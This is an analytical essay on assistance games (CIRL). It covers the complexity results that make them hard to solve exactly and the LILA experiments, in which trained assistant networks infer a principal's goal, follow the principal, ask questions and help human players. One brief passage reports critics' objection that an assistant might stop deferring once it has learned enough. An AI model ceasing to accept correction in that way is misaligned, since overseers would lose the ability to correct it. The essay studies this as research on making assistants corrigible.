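# Learned interactive assistance (Woodward, Finn and Hausman) as a reply to the intractability of assistance games

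## Assistance games and the objection that they cannot be solved exactly

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on a task whose goal only the person knows. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which measures how well their joint behaviour serves the person's goal. The machine has to work out that goal from what the person does. AI researchers took up the model because designers misstate objectives, and a machine built to maximise a misstated objective will go on maximising it. A machine that is unsure of the goal, and whose reward depends on the true one, has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

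The model also has a reputation for being impossible to compute with. The best behaviour for the two players depends on everything the person might want, everything either of them might do, and everything the machine might come to believe. The number of combinations becomes enormous even in small problems. Woodward, Finn and Hausman replied in 2020 by training neural networks to play small assistance games by trial and error, without an exact solver. How well this answers the objection depends on what "cannot be solved" means, and critics have used the phrase in more than one sense.

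### The definition

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition of an assistance game that most later work uses. The game was first called CIRL, after the paper's title. Its two players are a principal (the paper's "human"), who knows the goal, and an assistant (the paper's "robot"), who does not. The game has a set S of world states, a set of actions for each player (A_H for the principal and A_R for the assistant), and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The reward parameter θ represents the goal and belongs to a set Θ of possible goals.

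Each game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the principal sees θ. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). An exact solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that provably achieves the highest expected discounted sum of this reward.

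Because the principal and the assistant share a reward, both benefit when the principal teaches and the assistant learns, even though the definition doesn't reward either activity directly. This can be checked by hand in an office-supplies example from the same paper. Each paperclip earns θ and each staple earns 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The principal can make two items first, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

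Suppose θ is 0.49, so the principal very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the assistant, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that expects people to make what they like best then infers that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the assistant infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the optimal pair of policies, the principal makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the assistant, she would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

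The same arithmetic gives the value of asking a question. If every θ were equally likely and the assistant had to choose before seeing anything, its best choice would be 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it knew θ, it would expect a reward of about 67.8. So if the assistant could also ask for θ and get a truthful answer, asking would be worthwhile even if it reduced the reward by up to about 17.8, although the reward has no term for questions.

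### From two players to one planner

The standard model of a single agent making a series of decisions is the Markov decision process: the agent sees the state, acts, collects a reward and lands in a new state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, hides part of the state. The agent then has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each way the hidden part might be, and revise it as evidence comes in. In an assistance game the hidden part is θ and the evidence is the principal's behaviour. If π(a | s, θ) is the chance that a principal with goal θ takes action a in state s, then after seeing a the assistant updates by Bayes' rule:

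new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π(a | s, θ)

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several agents on one team, each with private information. It is far harder to solve than a single-agent POMDP, because each agent has to allow for everything the others may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the result that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve all of them in time polynomial in the problem's size. General methods take doubly exponential time.

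An assistance game is a relatively simple Dec-POMDP, because its only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees whatever both players see, but not θ, and tells both of them what to do at each step. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and its best policy corresponds to the best pair of policies in the original game. An optimal assistant can therefore act on just the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the history of play.

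The difficulty now lies in the number of instructions the coordinator can give. Since the coordinator cannot see θ, it must give the principal a rule that covers every possible goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a cooking game in which the principal wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. A typical instruction would be "prepare bread if you want the sandwich, tomatoes if you want the soup", together with an ingredient for the assistant to prepare. There are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's |A_R| actions, so the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| joint actions at every step.

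If each player has five moves, such as four directions and standing still, the coordinator has 5² × 5 = 125 joint actions with two goals. With twenty goals it has 5²⁰ × 5, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁴, although the number of hidden states has grown only tenfold. Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so solving a game with twenty goals this way is infeasible.

### How hard the assistant's own problem is

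The problem remains hard even without the coordinator, when the assistant knows how the principal behaves. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies a principal who does no strategic planning and follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and her goal. The assistant knows this policy, and only the goal is hidden. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and few computer scientists expect its hardest members to have fast algorithms.

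The proof reduces a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified formula is true, to an assistance problem. The formula has the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ ...", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a possible goal, and the assistant isn't told which one is the actual goal. The principal sets the "for every" variables by tossing coins, the assistant sets the "there is" variables, and the reward is 1 if the goal clause ends up true. The assistant learns nothing about the goal from the coin tosses, so it can be certain of the reward only if it can always make every clause true, which is possible exactly when the formula is true.

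Fern and colleagues call the games constructed in this proof "quite pathological". The principal's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information, which is seldom true of people working on a task. So they studied a narrower class, in which the assistant offers a helping action before each of the principal's moves, the principal accepts whenever the offer suits her goal, and a wrong offer carries no penalty. One example is opening doors for someone walking through a building. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete for this class.

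Yet a simple rule does nearly as well as the optimum. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what it has seen and offers the action that would suit the largest share of them. Each refused offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so an assistant that starts by treating all goals as equally likely can make at most log₂|Θ| mistakes. That means at most four wrong offers for twenty goals and nineteen for a million. This guarantee proves that a problem can be easy to solve well even when it is intractable to solve exactly. But it depends heavily on the assumption that wrong help is harmless, and it would not hold in a game where the assistant can use up the last tomato.

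### Faster solvers, and what they leave standing

Malik and colleagues removed the coordinator's exponential list of rules without giving up exactness. A standard POMDP solver works backwards from the last step, building plans that specify the assistant's current action and its response to each action the principal might take next. Because each plan already fixes the assistant's future responses, and the principal knows θ and sees the state, the solver can calculate her best action directly for each θ instead of trying every rule she might follow. This shrinks the action set from |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| to |A_R|, or from 4.8 × 10¹⁴ to 5 in the game with five moves and twenty goals.

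In the cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111, making it about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about a third of a second. Adding a third ingredient made the old method time out after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The new method also works with a principal who makes mistakes, provided we can specify how her choices depend on the value of her options.

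The solutions include the teaching behaviour that the theory predicts. In one game, a principal who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits, because picking any ingredient might mislead the assistant.

Even with the speed-up, the solver has to plan over beliefs. A plan must include a response to every action the principal might take, then to every action after that. With five moves each, the assistant has 5 one-step plans, 15,625 two-step plans and about 4.7 × 10²¹ three-step plans, before the solver discards those that can never be best. Discarding plans helps a great deal in small games but does not change how the problem grows, and Malik and colleagues describe their method as still far from the high-dimensional, continuous real world.

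Two papers from July 2026 make more progress by studying situations that don't require a long plan. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a one-step game that the same two players repeat many times. In each round, the principal sees a fresh θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both collect the reward. The players have to develop a shared code as they go. The paper gives a polynomial-time learning algorithm for each player. With these algorithms, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

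The same paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large family of problems that most experts consider hard. Suppose the principal has k actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant attaches one response to each signal, and each response satisfies some of her possible preferences. Choosing the best k responses is then the maximum coverage problem (pick k sets that together cover as many items as possible), for which 1 − 1/e is the known limit on what efficient algorithms can guarantee. Exact assistance is therefore hard even when there is only one step and the assistant has no belief to carry forward.

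The 63% is a worst-case lower bound, and a particular game may allow much more. However, "polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of possible goals. This helps little when goals are built out of parts, as in the house-building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, which is the case the 2016 definition describes.

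*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) solves a class of games exactly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

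If the person places her block at the side, an assistant that assumes she acts as though alone learns too little, because that move fits both shapes. If it initially gave the first shape a probability below one-third, it will complete the second whatever she does. A more sophisticated assistant reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put her block on top, where her intention would be clear. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape and completes that shape correctly.

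The method works whenever the principal can signal each goal with a different action without any loss. Her first move then removes all uncertainty, and the rest of the game is ordinary planning with a known goal. But this requires at least as many actions as goals. With five moves she can signal at most five goals, so the twenty-goal game does not meet the condition. The authors tested the method only on the two-shape example, and they regard belief-space planning in general as still intractable for an assistant that has to respond in real time, even after the 2018 improvement.

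### Three claims inside one objection

People who object that assistance games cannot be solved may be claiming any of the following:

(a) Exact solutions are out of reach in the worst case.

(b) Good approximate solutions are out of reach in practice.

(c) Approximate solutions lose the guarantees that made the framework attractive.

Nobody in this literature disputes claim (a). It follows from theorems, given the usual conjectures about complexity classes, and the framework's supporters proved most of those theorems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging".

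The practical claim, (b), seems to be the one that kept researchers away. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the field largely dismissed assistance games in complex settings because acting well under uncertainty about the reward is considered computationally intractable, and because training an assistant requires a human model, a program that predicts how a person will respond to the assistant. The works they cite for the intractability are complexity results, so the dismissal draws a practical conclusion from worst-case theorems. The helping-action games of Fern and colleagues show why that inference is unsafe.

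Hadfield-Menell has made a version of (b) himself. He told Filan (2021), host of a podcast on AI risk research, that tracking the kinds of uncertainty one would want in a truly advanced system was "beyond the capability of current inference systems". He was assuming an assistant that performs explicit Bayesian inference about objectives, though he thought the formalism easy enough to build into near-term systems. In online discussions, alignment researchers have complained more bluntly that inference scales impractically with the environment's size and duration. One of them likes the framework and calls it a first step.

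Claim (c) concerns safety. In an exact solution, the assistant's questions and its deference follow from maximising the principal's true reward, given a correct prior and model of her behaviour. An approximate policy maximises something close to that reward, and how close may matter a lot. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers the closest support in print, warning that slightly misspecified reward functions can lead an assistant to do direct harm. That warning concerns errors in the inferred goal, which an exact solver with a bad model of the principal would also make. The forum version fits claim (c) better. It holds that training selects a program that scores well, and that such a program need not track its uncertainty about the goal.

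Critics also object that an assistant will stop deferring once it has learned enough, and that nobody knows how to infer human preferences from human behaviour. These objections are serious, but they would apply even if assistance games could be solved exactly, so they are separate from the question of computation.

An experiment with trained agents can bear directly only on (b). A neural network can play well without any proof that it plays optimally, and a good result in one game cannot refute a worst-case theorem. A high score also does not show how the network would behave when its belief is badly wrong or the situation is unlike any in its training, which is where the guarantees in (c) would have to hold. Even for (b), the strength of the evidence depends largely on the size of the game. Exact methods already solve the game with six recipes in a third of a second, so a trained network's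 success in that game would be little evidence about games that no exact solver can handle.

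## How the agents were trained and what they learned to do

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019, published at the AAAI conference in 2020), Woodward, Finn and Hausman sought a better way to tell a machine what task to do. People normally use rewards or demonstrations. A reward is a single number and carries little information. A demonstration takes effort and may contain more than the machine needs. For example, if a robot is unloading the dishwasher, pointing at the right drawer may be enough. People also often supply rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help. Woodward, Finn and Hausman proposed letting the person and the machine act side by side, and training the machine to pick up the task from whatever the person does.

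Woodward, Finn and Hausman do not present their work as an answer to the intractability objection. Their only mention of CIRL is a footnote comparing their tasks with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Rohin Shah, however, welcomed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, as a sign that ideas from CIRL were reaching deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites the agents as networks "solving an assistance game". Calling such games tractable in practice is an inference from the results, which Woodward, Finn and Hausman did not draw.

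### Training the pair

Woodward, Finn and Hausman call their training framework LILA. One neural network plays the principal, standing in for a person, and a second plays the assistant. In the basic game, they share a 5×5 grid with ten objects of two shapes, such as circles and squares. One shape is the target class, which is the θ of this game. A game lasts ten time steps, and at each step both agents simultaneously move one cell in any of four directions or stay where they are. An agent collects an object by entering its cell, and both agents then earn +1 if the object belongs to the target class and −1 if it doesn't.

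A round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws 100 tasks at random. A task fixes where the objects lie and which class is the target.
2. It clears both networks' memories and plays each task for ten steps. Each network receives every cell of the grid as eight bits, which say whether the cell is in view, who is in it, what object it holds and whether that object is worth collecting. The assistant's copy has zeros in place of the bits about what to collect.
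3. At each step a network takes the action it currently rates highest, except that one time in twenty it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying new things.
4. When the games are over, the program uses the recorded rewards to adjust the weights of both networks.

A training run repeats this 150,000 times, for a total of 15 million games. That is a lot of training for a game with two possible goals, but the trained networks can then play new layouts without further training.

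The assistant never observes the rewards, so it can't pick up a circle, notice that it has lost a point and switch to squares. Within a game, its only evidence about the target class is what the principal does. Over millions of games, training changes the assistant's weights, and it learns to infer what principals want from their actions. Within a single game the weights stay fixed, and only the contents of its memory change as it learns what this principal wants.

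### The learning rule

Each network estimates a quantity called Q: the total future reward to expect after taking action a, given the current observation o and a memory h of the game so far. Write i for the agent (principal or assistant), r for the shared reward and γ for a discount slightly below 1. The rule compares each estimate with a target built from what happened next:

target: y(i,t) = r(t) + γ · max over a′ of Q_i(o(i,t+1), a′, h(i,t+1))

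loss: L = ½ · Σ over i and t of [y(i,t) − Q_i(o(i,t), a(i,t), h(i,t))]²

Suppose a network estimates the value of a move at 2.0. The move collects a target object, for a reward of 1, and the network estimates the value of its best next move at 1.8. With γ at 0.95, the training target is 1 + 0.95 × 1.8 = 2.71, so the update raises the estimate slightly from 2.0 toward 2.71. The program treats the training target as a fixed number during the update.

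The rule has no term for goals, beliefs or teaching, but teaching can still be rewarded because the same r appears in both agents' targets. If the principal's first step towards a square leads the assistant to collect three squares later, those three points feed back, step by step, into the principal's estimate for that first step. Similarly, an assistant that holds back and watches gets more reward from its later moves, and that reward feeds back into its estimate for waiting.

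The rule also avoids the heavy computation that exact methods require. It never enumerates the principal's possible rules or the assistant's possible plans, and it doesn't require the probabilities that govern the game, because it learns from games already played. However, it comes with no proof of optimality. According to the project page for *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, the two networks share no weights and the program updates each one separately. Each network is therefore part of the other's environment, which keeps changing as both learn. The two agents may settle into a pair of habits that neither can improve on by changing alone, even when a better pair exists.

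### Memory and movement

When the principal picks up a square, it disappears from the grid, so an assistant that saw only the current grid would lose the evidence of what the square was. An exact assistant would preserve that evidence in its belief about θ. The trained assistant instead has a recurrent network, which passes 50 numbers from each time step to the next and learns during training what to record in them.

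Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, had already used a recurrent network this way. In their game, a person repeatedly suggests one of four options with unknown payoffs, and a robot decides which one to take. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions. Because she is still learning what she likes, the robot would need a belief about her beliefs. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls that the solvers of the time tracked such beliefs explicitly and scaled very poorly, so the team trained a network to track them implicitly. They trained only the robot, pairing it with fixed programs that played the person. Woodward, Finn and Hausman train both sides, so the principal can also learn to teach.

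The principal cannot send messages. Earlier researchers had given cooperating agents a communication channel, and the agents invented codes that people found hard to interpret. If a network learns that signal 3 means "squares", a human partner cannot guess that. Walking towards a square is easier to understand, because a person who wanted squares would do it anyway. Woodward and colleagues restricted both agents to movement, hoping the learned behaviour would still work when a person replaced the principal network.

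### Experiment 1: watching and helping

In the first experiment, both agents see the whole grid. Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained ten pairs from scratch and tested them on 100 tasks not seen in training. Experiment 1A has no penalty for moving. In Experiment 1B, each move by the principal carries a penalty of 0.4, a rough proxy for the effort a person would rather avoid. For comparison, they trained a principal on its own, an assistant without memory and an assistant that can see the target class. The table gives the average reward per game and how much of it came from each agent's actions.

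| Players | 1A: total | 1A: principal | 1A: assistant | 1B: total | 1B: principal | 1B: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| With memoryless assistant | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| With ordinary assistant | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| With informed assistant | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

On one reading of these figures, the ordinary assistant delivers about 67% of the benefit of an informed one in 1A, from (4.6 − 4.0) / (4.9 − 4.0), and about 86% in 1B, from (3.6 − 1.2) / (4.0 − 1.2). The 1A figure is rough because a lone principal already does so well that there is little left to gain. Moving the 4.6 up or down by its reported spread of 0.2 puts the share between 44% and 89%. Moving the 3.6 in 1B by its own spread gives 82% to 89%.

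Experiment 1B is a better test of assistance than Experiment 1A because the principal needs help. Making ten moves would reduce its reward by 4.0, which equals the total reward a principal earns alone in Experiment 1A. A principal with a trained assistant gives a brief hint and lets the assistant do the rest.

In one of the recorded games, the assistant learns the target class from the principal's failure to move. Bayes' rule explains why this can work. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a circle beside the principal. A principal that wanted circles would move toward it 80% of the time, and one that wanted squares would do so only 10% of the time. If the principal stays put, an assistant that began with even odds should lower its probability that the principal wants circles from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

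Without the recurrent network, the assistant has no memory and helps little or not at all. In 1A it moves 80% of the time but never collects an object, and the pair's score is statistically the same as the lone principal's. In 1B it helps somewhat, probably because the principal's position gives a clue even in a single snapshot, but the pair captures only 29% of the possible gain. The comparison shows that memory is necessary, but not whether the contents of that memory resemble a probability.

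*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), a companion paper, describes a simpler game in which the two agents move along a line of five cells for 100 time steps. Twenty objects appear one after another at alternate ends, about half of them worth collecting, and each move by the principal subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The principal earns 5.99 alone and 9.29 with the assistant, out of a possible 10. With the assistant, the principal makes 3.98 moves instead of 29.48, which accounts for 2.55 of the 3.30 gain.

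After training, the principal collects the first object if it is good and stays still if it is bad, in which case the assistant infers that the other class is good. Either way, the assistant collects the good objects from then on. During training, the principal first learned to collect objects itself, then the two learned to collect them jointly, and finally the principal left the collecting to the assistant. That order makes sense because an assistant can't learn anything from a principal that doesn't yet act on its goal.

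### Experiment 2: following the principal

In the second experiment, each agent sees only the cells within one step of itself. All the objects lie around the outer edge of the grid and both agents start in the centre, so neither can see any objects at first. An assistant that moved away from the principal would not see what the principal did.

The trained assistant stays with the principal until it sees an action that reveals the target class, then leaves to collect objects by itself. The pair scores 4.7 on average, 2.8 from the principal and 1.9 from the assistant. Woodward and colleagues give no scores here for a lone principal or an informed assistant, so the share of the possible gain can't be calculated. The 4.7 also isn't comparable with the 4.6 in Experiment 1A, because the objects are in different places.

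An agent that needs information should follow the principal, and the timing of the assistant's departure supports the reading that it follows for this reason. A control with an assistant that already knew the target class would have made the case stronger, since that assistant should have no reason to follow. Less sensibly, both agents of a pair tend to make their first move in the same direction in every game, and the direction varies between training runs. This seems to be a private convention, which the ban on messages was supposed to discourage.

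### Experiment 3: asking a question

The third and smallest experiment tests whether questions and answers can emerge. The grid is a short L-shaped corridor with one object. Each agent again sees only one cell around itself, and each move by the principal carries a penalty of 0.1. In half of the tasks, the assistant can see whether the object is worth collecting, but the principal doesn't know which tasks these are.

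This uncertainty makes a question useful. The assistant knows half the time whether the object is wanted, so unprompted help would often be wasted effort, and the principal does better to wait for a sign that the assistant needs it. If the assistant never knew, the principal might as well show it straight away. The pair learned a routine in which an assistant that can't tell whether the object is wanted moves into the principal's view. The principal then steps to where it can see the object. If the object is wanted, the principal takes one more step towards it. Otherwise, the principal stays still. The assistant collects the object or leaves it accordingly.

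The average total score of 0.4, with 0.5 from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal, fits this description. If the object is wanted in half the tasks, an assistant that always gets it right earns 0.5 on average. The principal is asked in half the games and moves once or twice when asked, so it averages 0.75 moves and loses 0.075, for an expected total of 0.425. Without communication, the assistant could safely collect the object only in games where it already knew the object was wanted, for an average of 0.25. If the principal answered in every game without being asked, the total would be 0.35. The gap between 0.35 and 0.425 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.1, so the evidence that the assistant asks comes from the recorded games rather than the scores.

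The assistant's move resembles a question, though it also has a practical use, because the assistant sees such a short distance that it has to be near the principal to see the answer at all. The principal stays put until the assistant appears and then goes to look at the object, as someone who had been asked would. As in the office-supplies example, the reward has no term for asking.

The experiment shows that agents can learn to ask questions through joint training, but it leaves open whether they would do so in an unfamiliar situation. The corridor allows only eight different tasks, so Woodward and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight they had trained on. With 15 million games per run, the agents had played each task nearly two million times.

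The meaning of the question also depends on when the assistant asks it. In one recorded game, the assistant already knows that the object is bad and correctly leaves it alone, but later it drifts into the principal's view and the principal doesn't respond. This does no harm, because the assistant had nothing to ask. But since the movement counts as a question only early in the game, an assistant that became unsure halfway through might get no answer. Woodward, Finn and Hausman suggest that starting the agents at different random steps could prevent such habits.

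### How well the games fit the definition

Experiment 1 matches the 2016 definition almost exactly. The agents don't observe each other's actions, but they see the whole grid and can infer those actions from changes in position. The reduction to a single coordinator therefore applies, and with only two goals, the coordinator has few joint actions to choose from.

The reduction works only if θ is the sole piece of private information, so it doesn't cover Experiments 2 and 3. In Experiment 2 each agent sees things the other can't, and in Experiment 3 only the assistant knows whether it already has the answer. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games with this kind of partial observation and point out that they are as hard as two-player Dec-POMDPs in general. The networks in these two experiments therefore learned to play games from a harder class than the one the reduction covers.

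But a complexity class describes how difficulty grows with size, and these games are tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues list the study among small-scale assistance games with around ten or fewer possible goals. This one has two, so in Experiment 1 the assistant's belief is a single number, the probability that circles are the target. One layout has at most 25 × 25 positions for the agents and 2¹⁰ combinations of remaining objects, which with the two goals makes at most 1.28 million hidden states. That might strain a general-purpose solver, but it is far from obvious that it would be too many for a solver written for these games, and the corridor in Experiment 3 should be much easier.

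Woodward and colleagues did not compute an exact solution for any of their games, and the informed assistant's score is a useful reference but not the optimum. An assistant that has to discover the goal will usually lose some time, so even the best possible one may score below the informed pair's 4.9 or 4.0. The trained pairs could therefore be achieving more than 67% and 86% of the optimal score. But the informed pair was also trained and may not play perfectly. In Experiment 1B its principal contributes nothing, although it would gain 0.6 by picking up a neighbouring target that its partner had no time to reach.

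Chan and colleagues had better benchmarks for their bandit game. One of their simulated people repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches after one that wasn't. Her next suggestion therefore reveals the last reward, and they prove that a perfect robot could do as well with her as an ideal player who saw every reward. The trained robot fell short of the best choice by 3.5 points over 50 rounds, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player, and they attribute the difference to approximate training. Chan also recalls running a standard POMDP solver for hours to confirm that the learned policies were optimal in some environments.

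The game in *Training an Interactive Helper* is simple enough to work out the best opening by hand, which allows a limited check on what Woodward, Finn and Hausman's agents learned. When the first object is a good one, the principal should take a single step as a signal and leave the object to the assistant, but the trained principal collected it itself.

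## Whether the trained assistants could help people

In the first three experiments, both the assistant and the principal were networks. An assistant trained with a single artificial principal may learn to interpret only that principal's behavior, so Woodward and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which people acted as the principal.

### Experiment 4: ten people and ten assistants

The game again uses a 5×5 grid, ten objects and ten time steps, but the objects are now lemons and plums. Each agent's network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image, taken from above and centred on that agent. The image shows the whole grid when the agent is in the middle, and less of it as the agent moves towards an edge. The principal's moves carry no penalty. If both agents try to enter the same cell, the principal gets it.

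Ten participants who didn't know the research each played with a different one of the ten trained assistants. They read in the instructions that the assistant would have to learn from them which fruit was right. After ten practice games in each condition, every participant played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, with the starting condition chosen at random. The table gives the average reward per game.

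| Players | Total | Principal | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Person with assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Network alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

The assistants raised people's scores by 0.4 and networks' scores by 0.7. Woodward and colleagues ran a t-test on the change in each participant's score, which removes the differences between good and bad players, and found the gain for people with a confidence above 99%. That gain looks doubtful only when compared with the reported spreads, which are 0.4 for people with an assistant and 0.3 for people alone.

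With ten participants, a two-sided test reaches that level only if the average change is at least 3.25 times its standard error. The standard error was therefore at most about 0.12, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, or narrower. The assistants almost certainly helped on average, but ten people are too few to measure the gain precisely. We also can't distinguish people who are hard to read from assistants that read people badly, because each person had a different assistant. People could also learn their assistant's habits during the practice games, so they may have done some of the adapting.

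### A different learning rule, and the runs that failed

The learning rule from the first three experiments worked poorly with pictures. Most training runs became unstable, and their scores fell below 0.1 before training ended. This is partly because each network has to predict the shared reward without knowing what the other agent is doing. If the principal picks up a lemon while the assistant stands still, the assistant's estimate for standing still has to account for a point that the principal earned.

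Woodward and colleagues therefore replaced the two separate estimates with a joint one:

Q(both agents' actions) ≈ V + A_P(principal's action) + A_A(assistant's action)

V is the value of the situation, which a shared part of the network estimates from both agents' observations and memories. Each A is an advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available to that agent. Suppose V is 3.0, the principal makes its best move, and the assistant makes a move with an advantage of −0.5. The joint estimate is then 2.5, and training compares it with a single target for the pair. The advantages no longer have to account for points that the other agent scores.

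The sum is an approximation because it treats the two actions as having independent effects on future reward. This assumption fails when both agents head for the same lemon, because each move would be good by itself but one is wasted. The approximation lets the assistant choose an action using only its own advantages. V is used only in training, so a person can replace the principal afterwards without supplying anything to the network.

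The new rule reduced the share of training runs that failed only from 75% to 64%. Failing runs also collapsed sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7, which saved computing time. Zachary Robertson, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, thought the 64% failure rate raised doubts about whether the method would carry over to less trivial environments.

Woodward and colleagues report ten training runs per experiment and ten assistants in the user study, but they don't say how they treated the failed runs. If each run has a 36% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 1 in 27,000. They probably either kept training until they had ten good pairs, which would take about 28 runs on average, or used networks saved before a collapse. Choosing assistants by their scores with artificial principals would not bias the comparison between people with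 and without help, but it means the user study shows how well successful assistants help people, rather than how well the assistant from a typical run would.

The pictures make the result more interesting as a reply to the intractability objection, but they don't make the game harder. An exact solver would need someone to translate the images into states, while the networks learned to work without that translation. But there are still only two possible goals, and a programmer with access to the game's code could give the solver the states directly.

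### When the assistant guessed wrong

People with an assistant scored 0.4 less than the artificial pairs. Woodward and colleagues traced the gap to the 12% of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, people with an assistant scored 4.7, statistically the same as the artificial pairs. The researchers conclude that the assistants coordinate with people as well as with networks once they have the right goal, and that the difficulty is inferring that goal.

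This is plausible, but the comparison favors the human pairs. It leaves out the worst games only on their side, which may be why they come out slightly ahead. A sample of ten could also miss a modest difference.

The average score in the wrong games, w, follows from the other figures. Since 0.88 × 4.7 + 0.12 × w = 4.2, w is about 0.5. Because the published numbers are rounded, w could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.5, still far below the 3.8 that people scored alone. The same calculation for each player suggests that the person earned about 3.6 in these games, almost as much as alone, while the assistant lost about 3 points by picking up the wrong fruit.

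A correct guess therefore scores about 0.9 higher than playing alone, and a wrong one about 3.3 lower, so the person is better off alone if the assistant guesses wrong in more than about 21% of games. The simple rule that Fern and colleagues analysed did well because refusing an offer carried no penalty. Here the assistant acts without asking, and the person can't undo what it collects.

The assistant also never corrected itself in these games, which is troubling. Someone who has collected three or four lemons has made the goal fairly obvious, and the assistant could usually see most of the grid. Its memory may have settled on one fruit early and not changed with later evidence, or the assistant may have done most of the damage before the person had revealed much. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

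Woodward and colleagues blame co-adaptation, in which two agents trained together come to rely on conventions that a new partner doesn't share. Their example is the principal's habitual first move in Experiment 2, which varies in direction between training runs. If an assistant's principal always opened by moving left, that move carried no information, and the assistant may have learned to ignore it. It would then miss the clue when a person opens by walking right, straight towards a lemon.

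Woodward, Finn and Hausman propose to remedy this by training each assistant with a population of principals. If some principals first move left and others first move right, the assistant can't rely on either habit.

### Shah's prediction and the first test of it

Rohin Shah gave a different explanation for why the assistants worked with people in his 2019 newsletter comment. He argued that such simple games leave the principal only a few reasonable strategies, so a person and a trained network will tend to behave alike. He did not expect assistants to transfer to people in more complex environments, where there are many ways to interact.

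Later that year, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points. Both know the goal, so this isn't an assistance game. It tests whether an agent can coordinate with a stranger, but not whether it can find out what the stranger wants.

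Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself, to agents trained with a human model. To make the model, they recorded people playing about 16 games together in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They also trained agents in a population.

Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two types. They were clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if all traffic would go in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

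Shah's prediction held, but the effect was weaker than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the agents' odd habits and adjusted to them, which the imitation network couldn't do.

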